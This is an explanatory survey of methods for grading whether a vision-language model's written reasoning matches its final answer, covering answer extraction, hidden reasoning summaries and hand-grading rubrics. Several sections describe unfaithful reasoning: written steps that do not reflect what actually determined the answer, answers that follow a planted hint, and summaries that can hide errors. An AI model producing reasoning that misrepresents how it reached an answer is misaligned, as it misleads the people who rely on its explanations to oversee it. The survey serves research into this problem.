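# Whether a Vision-Language Model's Written Reasoning Matches Its Final Answer

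## Written reasoning, final answers and the four ways they can combine

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. When asked about a photograph, chart or diagram, it usually writes out some reasoning and then states an answer. It can give a wrong answer after sound reasoning or a right answer after faulty reasoning. A score that counts only correct answers misses both cases, so some researchers grade the reasoning and the answer separately.

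*Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the design that most VLMs share. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, one set for each small patch. A projector converts those features into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted image and the question, and generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. The written reasoning and the answer are therefore parts of one continuous text, and nothing in the design forces the answer to follow from the reasoning.

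The written reasoning is the set of steps that a model writes to reach or justify its answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a term from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues found that very large text-only models wrote their own steps and solved many more maths problems when a few worked solutions came before the question. They described the steps as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Many later VLMs write such steps without worked examples because their developers trained them to. The final answer is the option, number or other output that an evaluator compares with the reference solution.

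### Why benchmarks score the final answer

Evaluations often mark only the final answer, largely because it is easier to mark than the reasoning. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released about 760,000 questions on about 250,000 images and noted that a program could mark many of the answers, since they were only a few words long or came from a closed list of options. Reasoning is harder to mark because two correct solutions may share hardly a sentence, and someone has to check each claim against the image. Marking it is expensive even without images. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) could mark final answers by matching strings, since every answer was a whole number. To mark the steps, they needed annotators who could follow the mathematics, and the expense limited them to one dataset.

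Answer-only scoring remains common. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) includes among its examples MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning over images, and MMMU, which sets expert-level questions from many disciplines. Some benchmark designers still mark only answers but try to make lucky guesses rarer. MMEvalPro, for instance, tests models on linked sets of three questions. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning, objects that high accuracy leaves it unclear whether a model understood the image and the question or relied on superficial patterns.

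### The four-cell table

An invented example shows what grading only the final answer misses. A bar chart has two bars, A with a height of 12 and B with a height of 20. The question asks for the difference in height, and the options are (A) 6, (B) 8, (C) 10 and (D) 32. The correct option is (B). Four invented responses cover the four combinations of grades for the reasoning and the final answer.

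| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning correct** | Reads the bars as 12 and 20, computes 8, picks (B) | Reads the bars as 12 and 20, computes 8, picks (C) |
| **Reasoning wrong** | Reads the bars as 10 and 18, computes 8, picks (B) | Reads the bars as 12 and 22, computes 10, picks (C) |

In a study, researchers count the responses in each cell of this table to calculate how common each combination is. The top right cell is for responses with correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and the bottom left is for responses with wrong reasoning but a correct answer.

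Every response in the left column gets full marks for accuracy. The response that misread both bars scores the same as the flawless one, because its two errors are the same size and cancel in the subtraction. Multiple-choice questions can also be answered correctly through a guess or a near miss. A blind guess here is right one time in four, and a model that read bar B as 20.5 would compute 8.5 and could still choose the nearest option, 8. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) documents both in text-only models. In the right column, a response that did all the work correctly and then named the wrong option gets no credit.

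*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in a VLM trained to reason at length. Some of the model's responses described things the image did not show but still reached the correct answer, while another described the image accurately but reached a wrong one.

In that last case, a response's place in the table depends on which steps the grader checks. Suppose a model correctly reads the bars as 12 and 20, but writes that 20 minus 12 is 10 and picks (C). A grader who checks only the chart reading would record right reasoning and a wrong answer, while one who checks every step would mark both wrong. Uppaal and colleagues judged only the steps that describe the image, and traced the wrong answer in their example to a later error of logic. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) concerns a similar failure, in which a VLM reads each relevant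 fact correctly but reaches a decision that the facts together rule out.

Barrios and Jin are even more lenient about what counts as sound reasoning. They present a response by Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, as sound reasoning with a wrong answer. The question was in how many years a country's net national savings exceeded their average. The model followed a suitable procedure, but it put the average at about 9.5% when the true figure was 6.294%, and it read one year's value as 13.5% when the chart showed 5.633%. If one false step makes reasoning wrong, this response belongs in the bottom right cell. Counts from two studies are comparable only if both used the same standard for sound reasoning.

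### Why two grades are not enough

A fifth invented response to the bar-chart question reads the bars as 12 and 22, computes a difference of 10, and picks (B) 8. Its reasoning is wrong and its answer is right, so it goes in the bottom left cell with the response that read the bars as 10 and 18. That earlier response picked the option its own working supports, since the difference between 10 and 18 is 8, but the new response contradicts its own working.

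Real models produce such contradictions. Barrios and Jin show one from LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small open model released in 2024. Asked which of three games consoles was the smallest, it correctly chose the middle one but wrote in its reasoning that the middle console was larger than the others. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar result. They started a model's reasoning with a false statement about which side of an object faced the camera, then let the model continue. The model chose the correct option even though its reasoning contradicted it.

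Written reasoning is consistent with an answer if it leads to that answer, whether or not either is correct. The fifth response lacks this consistency. When the reasoning is complete and correct, the answer grade also determines consistency. Correct reasoning about the chart leads to 8, so a response that reasons correctly is consistent only if it picks (B). When the reasoning is wrong, the two grades don't determine consistency, whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, a response that computed 10 and picked (D) 32 would fall in the same cell as the one that computed 10 and picked (C), though only the second is consistent.

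| Bars read as | Difference computed | Option picked | Reasoning correct? | Answer correct? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 20 | 8 | (B) 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 and 20 | 8 | (C) 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 and 18 | 8 | (B) 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 and 22 | 10 | (C) 10 | No | No | Yes |
| 12 and 22 | 10 | (B) 8 | No | Yes | No |

### Correctness, consistency and faithfulness

A person grading by hand can fill in every column of that table. Judging whether the reasoning is correct requires the image and enough knowledge of the subject to check the steps, while judging consistency requires only the question and the response. Graders will disagree on hard cases, but they can see all the evidence they need.

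Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. Two models could write identical responses that read the bars as 12 and 20, compute 8 and pick (B). One might have reached (B) through the subtraction, while the other picked it because someone had put an asterisk beside that option, and would have done so whatever the bars showed. Only the first response is faithful, but a reader couldn't tell which one it was from the text alone.

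In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches the model's process, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because anyone who understood the process well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. In their worst case, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge believes a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program reached that prediction. They also expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable and would prefer to measure faithfulness by degrees.

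Uppaal and colleagues outline how a gap can arise between a VLM's written reasoning and its answer. The network's internal features can lead directly to the answer, through habits of language or accidental patterns in the training data. The written steps then justify a choice that did not depend on them, although evaluators tend to assume that the answer comes from those steps.

An answer that contradicts the written reasoning probably came from somewhere else, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove unfaithfulness. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) added hints to questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. In one response, the model wrote that the hinted answer was spatially impossible, then wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. The paper classes this response as inconsistent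 but faithful, because it gives the hint as the reason for the answer. In another response, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked more distant than a door, then concluded without explanation that the refrigerator was closer. Consistent reasoning can also be unfaithful, as the asterisk example shows. Wrong reasoning can be faithful, since a model that misread bar B as 22 may have picked (C) because of that misreading.

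Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly through experiments, such as altering the question or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary with the task and the model.

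Studies use these words differently. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" for what is defined above as consistency. They acknowledge this, explaining that the stronger property is difficult to test on many models at once. Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" to mean whether statements about the image are true, which is part of correctness. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) divides responses four ways by "perceptual" and "behavioral" faithfulness, and its examples of behavioral faithfulness depend on whether the final decision is correct. "Consistency" also has other meanings. In *Measuring and Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2023) break a question about an image into smaller ones and use the word for how often a model that gets all the smaller ones right also gets the main one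 right, and the reverse. A reported rate of "unfaithful" reasoning may therefore refer to false descriptions in one study and self-contradiction in another.

### Early studies

Researchers scored reasoning separately from answers before the current generation of VLMs. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018, formally published in 2019) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of 290,000 multiple-choice problems about film stills. A system chose one of four answers, then received the correct answer and chose one of four rationales for it. The best system in the study scored 65.1% on answers, 67.3% on rationales and 44.0% on both together, while people scored 91%, 93% and 85%. The system's joint score is almost exactly the product of its two separate scores, as one would expect if success on the answer had no bearing on success on the rationale. Because systems selected rationales instead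 of writing them, the results show how well a system could recognise a good justification, but not how it had chosen its answer. Wei and colleagues later read a small sample of reasoning that a text-only model had written itself. Their main text reports that all but two of 50 responses with correct answers had correct reasoning, and that 46% of 50 responses with wrong answers had reasoning that was correct apart from a minor slip. Uesato and colleagues turned this kind of check into a standard measurement called trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. They reported a trace error of 3.4% for their best system, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work. The 3.4% figure was a rough estimate, ranging from 0.0% if both raters had to find an error to 6.8% if one was enough. They kept trace error separate from the error rate on final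 answers because a teacher can easily discard a worked solution that ends in the wrong number, but bad steps that end in the right number are likely to reach the student. Their raters assessed only solutions with correct answers, so trace error does not count correct reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

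## Collecting the responses and grading the final answer

Before grading a response, researchers decide what format it should take, how much of the reasoning they need to see, what kind of question to ask and how many times to ask it. They also need a rule for grading the final answer. A poor choice in any of these can put a response in the wrong cell of the four-cell table.

### Response formats

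In free text, the model answers in its usual layout. This interferes least with its behaviour, but the grader has to decide where the reasoning ends and which statement is the final answer. If a response to the bar-chart question ends "The difference is 8, so (B), though if bar B is 22 then (C) fits", one grader could record (B) and another (C).

A prompt can instead ask the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, so that a program can separate them. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) tag only the answer in *VMMU*, a benchmark of 2,548 questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. They instruct the model to put its option letter in curly brackets. Tags make it easy to compare the answer with the reasoning, but the grader still has to search the reasoning for the step that failed.

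Named sections divide up the reasoning. If a prompt asks for "what the chart shows", "calculation" and "conclusion", a misread bar appears under the first heading and a subtraction error under the second. Researchers who tested GPT-4V on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz used sections of this kind. But the headings impose an order of work that the model might not otherwise have followed.

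A structured object, usually in JSON format, has a labelled field for each item. For the bar chart, the fields could be the height of A, the height of B, the difference and the option. A program can then check the subtraction, and whether the option matches the difference, without interpreting any prose. The order of the fields matters because a model writes from start to finish. If the answer field comes first, the model picks an option before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning can only justify that option. A single missing bracket can make the whole object unreadable to the program.

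According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, Claude models may refuse a prompt that asks for a reasoning section before the answer or a reasoning field in a JSON object. Anthropic classes such prompts as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Developers can still ask for a short explanation of the answer or the evidence behind it. A prompt that works on an open model may therefore produce refusals from Claude, and counting those refusals as wrong answers would understate Claude's accuracy. Anthropic also offers a setting that passes some refused requests to another Claude model, so a study that uses it has to record which model wrote each response.

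### Visible, summarised and hidden reasoning

Researchers can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, on their own computers and record every token it generates. The leading commercial models generate reasoning before the visible response, but their developers keep the original text of that reasoning private.

No setting returns the raw reasoning of a Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking* in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an empty reasoning field by default, and a developer who asks for the text receives a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withheld raw reasoning and provided a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models* in June 2026, when GPT-5.5 was its recommended reasoning model. Vercel, which provides access to other developers' models, documents the same kind of reasoning settings for the later GPT-6 Astra.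 Google's *Gemini thinking*, also as of June 2026, describes summaries on request for the Gemini 3 series. The OpenAI and Google guides predate both companies' newest models.

Anthropic says its summaries prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that related limits on how developers can handle the encrypted reasoning are meant to protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

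A summary can hide the fault that a grader is looking for. Suppose a model misreads the bars as 10 and 18, computes a difference of 8 and picks (B), the correct answer. If the summary includes only the comparison and the difference of 8, the grader sees no error and records correct reasoning with a correct answer. The summarising model could also introduce a mistake of its own. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but one misread number may not count as a key idea.

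Grading a summary can show whether the text that a user sees is true and whether the answer follows from it, but not how often the model's own reasoning was correct. In Claude's case, the summary also couldn't have influenced the answer, because the model that answers never receives it.

Researchers can instead ask the model to explain its reasoning in its visible response. Balasubramanian and colleagues used both methods in their study of hints. For OpenAI's o4-mini, they used the "detailed summary" that OpenAI provides. For Google's Gemini 2.5 models, they prompted the model to write its reasoning in the answer, and reported considerable success. Gemini wrote this text itself, so it is better evidence than another model's paraphrase. But Gemini wrote it after any hidden reasoning had finished, and may already have chosen an option by then. A difference between o4-mini and Gemini in such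 a study could come partly from the two kinds of text.

Some responses include no reasoning to grade. Claude may skip its internal reasoning on a simple request, and Anthropic then returns none. A more recent Japanese version of Google's guide, *Gemini の思考*, notes that some reasoning content, such as images, may have no text summary. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Leaving out all such responses can skew a sample, for instance by removing questions that were easy for the model. Treating missing text as faulty reasoning would be worse, so a study needs to count these responses separately.

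### Question types, repeated runs and settings

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model can often find the right option without the image. Dang and colleagues removed the charts, diagrams and photographs from their questions and told five commercial models to choose an option. The models averaged 51.47%, with Gemini-3-Pro reaching 64.01%, while random guessing would have scored 25.92%. About 7% of the questions were answerable from the text alone, which explains only a little of the improvement over guessing. The researchers sorted two models' responses by hand and found that most relied on subject knowledge or on eliminating unlikely options.

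An open question gives the model no options to eliminate and no nearest option to round its result to, so near misses are exposed. But the scorer has to recognise every acceptable way of writing the correct answer. Researchers have more reason to use open questions if they want a correct answer to be good evidence of a correct solution. They may prefer multiple choice if they mainly want to find wrong reasoning behind right answers, since it produces more cases.

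The same model can respond differently to the same question because it usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. Dang and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the models that allowed it and listed it as not applicable for reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o3. They also repeated the evaluation five times with 210 questions. Accuracy varied by about four percentage points for most of the five models, including GPT-4.1, which they listed at a temperature of zero. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

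Individual responses can vary between runs even when the ranking is stable. A model could score 60% in every run while getting different questions right, or reach the same answer by different reasoning. Studies that grade reasoning therefore benefit from repeated runs, like those researchers did on ConceptARC's visual puzzles. Researchers have to keep each piece of reasoning with the answer from the same run. If they take the most common answer from five runs, as some benchmarks do to improve accuracy, that answer has up to five different pieces of reasoning behind it, so it can't be assigned to a single cell of the four-cell table.

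Model developers have also removed some controls that researchers relied on. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells API users to omit temperature and two related sampling settings, so repeated runs are the main way to measure how much the model's responses vary. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that supply the opening words of the response. This rules out a common way to force an answer into a fixed format and the method Zhao and colleagues used to plant a false statement in a model's reasoning.

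Users can still adjust the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. Claude Fable 5.2 uses high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium, so a comparison at the default settings gives one model more room to reason than the other. Hidden reasoning also counts towards the limit on output length, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using its models.

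### Extracting and marking the answer

A program usually looks for the final answer in each response, matches it to an option or value, and compares it with the reference solution. Each step can fail even when the model has solved the problem.

Extraction fails when the program finds no answer or the wrong one. A rule that takes the first option letter in a response would record (A) from "(A) is too small, so the answer is (B)". A rule that takes the last letter would fail if the model added a remark about (D) after its conclusion. Answer tags avoid most of these mistakes if the model uses them. On average, Dang and colleagues could extract a valid option from 99.33% of responses from five commercial models and 95.07% of responses from ten open models.

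The researchers conclude that formatting was not a meaningful cause of errors, but Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, was an exception. Only 77.14% of its responses contained a valid option, and its reported accuracy was 38.37%, compared with 49.06% for the related Llama-4-Scout. If every unreadable response was counted as wrong, Maverick was right in about 50% of the responses that the program could read, and Scout in about 52%. The readable responses may have been to easier questions, so 50% is not a corrected score for Maverick. Even so, formatting could account for most of the reported gap between the two models.

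The scorer also needs a rule for matching answers to options. In one of the benchmark's mathematics questions, the options were (A) 1, (B) 53, (C) 10 and (D) 4. Gemini-2.5-Flash put a 5 in the curly brackets, which is neither a letter nor the value of any option. Had it written 4, a strict scorer would have rejected the response for lacking a letter, while a lenient one would have matched it to (D) and marked it correct. Some of the driving questions have numbered options, so a bare number is the right format for those. A response can also give a letter and a value that disagree, such as "(B) 10" for the bar chart, where 10 belongs to (C). If the scorer picks one without recording the disagreement, evidence of a contradiction is lost from the later comparison with the reasoning.

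Answers to open questions can be written in different but equivalent ways, such as one half, 0.5 and 50%, or 1.2 metres and 120 centimetres. Scorers can standardise spelling and units, compare numbers instead of characters, and use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. Values that a model estimates from a chart need a tolerance, which the researcher should set before seeing the results. Researchers often have a person or a model grade answers written in ordinary sentences.

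Responses without a readable final answer need their own category. If a response correctly computes 8 but reaches its length limit before stating a final answer, counting it as wrong would lower the model's measured accuracy and falsely record a case of right reasoning with a wrong answer. A missing answer is still a failure for a user who needs one, so a study can report accuracy both with and without these responses.

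### Reading the answer before the reasoning exists

A scorer can also skip extraction. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The scorer can compare the probabilities of the option letters at that point and record the most likely letter as the model's answer. This method is quick and always produces a valid option.

Reading the answer from letter probabilities can go badly wrong when the prompt asks for reasoning. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) examined scorers that add "Let me think step by step." to a question and then read the letter probabilities before the model has written anything. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba, on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions of which nearly half include an image. They compared this shortcut with a prompt that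 didn't ask for reasoning, and with extracting the answer after the model had written its reasoning.

| How the scorer obtained the answer | Accuracy, all 4,241 questions | Accuracy, 2,017 questions with images | Share of answers that were the first option, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for reasoning; reads letter probabilities | 80.76% | 83.49% | 52.30% |
| Requests reasoning; reads letter probabilities immediately | 45.48% | 45.27% | 94.08% |
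| Requests reasoning; lets the model write it, then extracts the answer | 75.24% | 80.61% | 42.09% |

One added sentence appeared to lower the model's accuracy by 35 percentage points, and the model regained most of that loss when it could follow the instruction in that sentence. The 75.24% accuracy is a low estimate because the researchers counted 215 responses with no recoverable answer as wrong. Accuracy was about 79% among the remaining responses.

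Most of the shortcut's errors came from a preference for the first option. Li and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options in five ways, and the shortcut still selected the first one 93.54% of the time. It scored 45.78% on the shuffled questions. Always choosing the first option would have scored 40.0%, because more than half of the questions had only two options. The first option was always labelled A, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the position from a preference for the letter.

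The request for reasoning made the model likely to continue with words such as "First" or "Let", and the total probability of the option letters fell about fourteenfold. This drop alone would not affect the score, because the scorer compares the letters only with one another. But the letters' relative probabilities also changed. In one example, the model gave the correct option, C, a probability of 0.904 without the request, but gave option A 0.980 with it. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it chose C.

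To find out whether the model had lost the correct answer or the scorer had missed it, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal values. They trained it on separate questions, using the values from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The probe found the correct option for 78.94% of the test questions after the request for reasoning and 84.27% without it. The information needed to choose the right option was therefore still largely present when the scorer recorded a wrong answer. The paper acknowledges that the probe doesn't show that the model would have used this information, but the recovery after written reasoning suggests that it often did.

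The size of the effect varied by model, dataset and prompt wording. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, the same model's accuracy fell by 54 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, lost only about 3 points on the ScienceQA questions with images. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 93.31% to 99.11%. The paper does not explain this exception or report how often the model chose the first option there. When the ScienceQA prompt ended with just "Reasoning:", accuracy fell by less than 4 points. The accuracy without a request for reasoning is also not a neutral measure of what the model knows. It fell from 80.76% to 52.32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts instead of the letters.

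So a scoring error can look like a mistake by the model. This would be especially serious for a study that took its answers from the shortcut and its reasoning from a separate run in which the model wrote freely. Many responses would seem to combine correct reasoning with a wrong answer, even though the model never drew that answer from that reasoning. Li and colleagues recommend reading the answer after the reasoning whenever the prompt asks for reasoning. If a scorer has to use letter probabilities, they advise leaving out the request for reasoning or requiring the next token to be an option letter. They also ask researchers to report whether the answer came from letter probabilities or written text, how the model's vocabulary represents the option labels, and whether any reasoning came before the answer.

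## Grading the reasoning by hand

After researchers record the final answers, someone who knows the subject usually has to read the reasoning alongside the image. Before grading begins, the researchers decide how much text each grade will cover and write a rubric defining the grades. They then choose graders, measure how well the graders agree, and settle the disagreements.

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates most of this procedure. Physicians graded the reasoning of GPT-4V, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4V, so its scores are now of historical interest, but anyone who grades reasoning by hand still faces the same choices.

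### What each grade covers

A grader can give each explanation a single grade. This is quick, and the grades can go directly into the four-cell table, but they don't show where the reasoning failed. An explanation with a misread bar and one with a subtraction error would both count as wrong.

Grading named components separately, such as reading the image and doing the calculation, would distinguish those two responses, but only if graders can tell the components apart. In *PDCR* (2026), a paper on training VLMs, two experts sorted 100 steps into perception and reasoning. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In puzzles such as ConceptARC's, where the model has to discover a hidden rule, graders can instead judge the rule the model states.

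Grading each step locates an error more precisely, but it raises the problem of inherited errors. Suppose a response misreads the bars as 12 and 22 and computes a difference of 10. The subtraction is valid, but the result is wrong because of the misreading. *DyCo-RL* (Lin, Shu and colleagues, 2026) accepts such a step as correct if it follows logically from the text before it. *MAGIC* (Wu, Seoh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about everyday photographs, gives an example in which annotators marked an inherited error as wrong. The model said a flowerpot was on a table when it was on the ground, then repeated the mistake in its conclusion, and the annotators corrected both sentences. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a text-only benchmark of school maths, avoids the problem by recording only the first wrong step.

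Some steps, such as "Let me look at the image," make no claim that a grader could check. Counting them as correct rewards a model for padding. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, a set of step-by-step solutions in which annotators could label such steps neutral. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), the set has 2,866 solutions with a total of 26,950 steps: 16,585 correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral. The share of correct steps is 68% if neutral steps are left out and 71% if they are counted as correct.

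Graders can also limit themselves to the steps that matter most. For *OMIBench*, a benchmark of science and maths Olympiad problems with several images each, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) had people review explanations by o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro for 100 problems. The reviewers found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. That figure can't be compared with VisualProcessBench's share of incorrect steps, because the problems were different and leaving out routine steps would tend to raise the error rate.

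### The rubric in the GPT-4V study

Jin and colleagues graded named components of ChatGPT's written reasoning. They used 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz that tests medical professionals on patient photographs, scans and other clinical images. Each question had five options and one correct answer. They entered the first 100 questions into the web version of ChatGPT in October 2023 and the rest in March 2024.

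They prompted GPT-4V to write three sections. Under "Image comprehension", it had to describe the image; under "Recall of medical knowledge", supply useful facts that the question did not mention; and under "Step-by-step reasoning", use the first two sections to reason towards an answer.

A senior medical student sorted the questions into nine specialties, and the researchers recruited one physician for each. The physicians answered the questions themselves, first from memory and then with outside resources. They then graded each section of GPT-4V's responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the quiz's official answer and explanation in front of them. They had to give a reason for any grade below correct.

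For image comprehension, a correct section identified every key visual element. A partially correct section identified most of them, with small omissions or inaccuracies that barely affected the overall interpretation. An incorrect section missed key elements, misinterpreted the image or described something that was not there. The rubric for medical knowledge similarly distinguished full, mostly accurate and seriously mistaken recall.

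GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working from memory. The difference was not statistically significant. With outside resources, the physicians reached 95.2%. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flaw in at least one section. Image comprehension was flawed in 27.2% of the correctly answered cases, step-by-step reasoning in 12.4% and medical knowledge in 8.9%.

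These percentages correspond to about 169 correct answers, of which 60 had flawed reasoning. The rates for each section work out to 46 flawed image descriptions, 21 flawed arguments and 15 flawed sections on medical knowledge. That makes 82 flawed sections in 60 responses, so at least 11 responses had flaws in more than one section. A single grade for each response would have given the same total of 60 but would not have shown that most of the flaws were in the image descriptions.

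### Whether "partially correct" counts as flawed

The 35.5% rate appears to include sections graded partially correct. Two of the paper's examples fit that grade better than "incorrect". In one, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, had the same cause. In the other, it chose the right answer about a patient's pupils without giving a sound reason to rule out a similar-looking condition.

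How to treat the middle grade depends on the purpose of the study. A hospital that wants to know how often an explanation could mislead a doctor might reasonably ignore a missed detail that was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A researcher who wants to know how often an explanation is entirely accurate would have to count it. Neither would get the information they need from a rate that combines trivial omissions with invented findings.

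The rubric for step-by-step reasoning makes it hard to exclude the middle grade, partially correct, from a count of flawed reasoning behind right answers. It defines incorrect reasoning as severely flawed and "leading to an incorrect conclusion". Partially correct reasoning reaches the final diagnosis but skips steps, relies on unsupported assumptions or has minor logical flaws. A severely flawed argument that reaches the right option fits neither definition. If the physicians followed the wording strictly, they could not have graded any argument for a correct answer as incorrect. Excluding partially correct reasoning would then remove every flawed argument from the count.

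A rubric that judges errors by their effect on the result has a similar weakness. In the bar-chart response that gave 12 and 20 as 10 and 18, correcting both values would leave the difference at 8, so a grader who considered only the result might call the errors minor. It is safer to treat a false claim as major if a later step uses it, even if correcting it would not change the answer.

Researchers can avoid choosing one threshold by keeping all three grades and reporting the rate with and without the middle grade. Jin and colleagues published their physicians' annotations, so other researchers can recount them.

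### Grading every sentence

Wu and colleagues graded a much finer unit, the sentence. They prompted four VLMs to reason step by step about photographs, split the responses into sentences and randomly selected one response for each question. Four computer science students with relevant experience then graded each sentence as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect sentence, they also wrote a full replacement that would fit into the original explanation. The test set has 698 responses, with 8,403 sentences and 2,700 corrections.

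One question was about the colour of a bottle with a plate to its right. The model correctly answered red, but it placed the plate in the wrong marked region of the photograph and wrote that the bottle was to the right of the plate instead of the left. The annotators corrected three of the nine sentences in its explanation. A single grade for the explanation would not have shown that the model reversed left and right.

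Writing a correction takes longer than ticking a box, but it makes the grader commit to a specific claim that another grader can check against the image. Wu and colleagues also used the corrections in a separate experiment, in which they inserted faulty steps into a model's reasoning and tested whether the model would repair them.

Sentence grades have to be combined into a single verdict on the reasoning before a response can go in the four-cell table. The responses averaged 12 sentences, so a rule that one wrong sentence makes the reasoning wrong would be very strict. A rule based on the share of correct sentences would be more lenient, but a response could then pass with one serious error among 11 harmless sentences. Jin's physicians weighed the errors themselves when they graded a whole section. With sentence grades, the researchers have to do this afterwards, preferably with a record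 of which errors the conclusion depended on.

Wu and colleagues also compared the share of correct reasoning sentences with answer accuracy for four models, which ranked in the same order on both measures. InternVL 2.5 was lowest, with 49.0% of its sentences correct and 48.7% answer accuracy, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was highest, with 61.4% and 70.0%. This is some evidence that better reasoning accompanies better answers, but four models is a very small sample. The annotators also checked each final answer before they graded the sentences, which could have made the two measures agree more closely.

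### Choosing the graders

Graders need to know the subject well enough to notice errors. Students can check where a plate stands in a photograph, but it may take a specialist to notice that a scan was misread. Lin and colleagues used annotators with graduate-level mathematical training for geometry and other visual maths problems. The VisualProcessBench annotators had at least a university degree and could skip questions they did not understand. Skipping prevents uninformed guesses but can remove the hardest questions from the sample, so researchers need to report how often it happens.

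The GPT-4V study has unusual evidence on whether a grader's expertise matters, because its physicians had answered the same questions themselves. Across the nine specialties, physicians who scored higher generally found more flaws behind GPT-4V's correct answers (rank correlation 0.917). Weaker graders may therefore have missed flaws, which would make the 35.5% figure too low. But each specialty had only one physician, so the result could also reflect differences in the specialties' difficulty or in GPT-4V's performance. With only nine physicians, one or two strict graders could also have strongly affected the correlation.

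A trial can identify unsuitable graders before they affect the results. Chen and colleagues trained graduate students to check and edit the reference solutions for *OMIBench*. The students first had to reach at least 80% agreement with an expert's labels on a 30-item test. Wu and colleagues gave their annotators ten practice examples and discarded the results. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training VLMs to look back at the image as they reason, required its ten annotators to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 with reference rankings. Its trial had only five examples, too few to measure anyone's reliability precisely.

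### Measuring agreement

If two graders agree on 86% of responses, part of that agreement may be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) gives a worked example of measuring annotator agreement, although its annotators labelled images for a benchmark rather than grading written reasoning. They agreed on 86% of labels in a sample of 120 examples. The researchers assumed 50% chance agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.36 ÷ 0.50, or 0.72.

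Researchers more commonly estimate chance agreement from how often each grader uses each label. Suppose both graders had called 80% of the examples "correct" and the rest "incorrect". They would agree by chance on 68% of examples (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.56. This correction matters for reasoning grades because most steps in a typical response are correct. Two careless graders who approved nearly everything would therefore agree most of the time.

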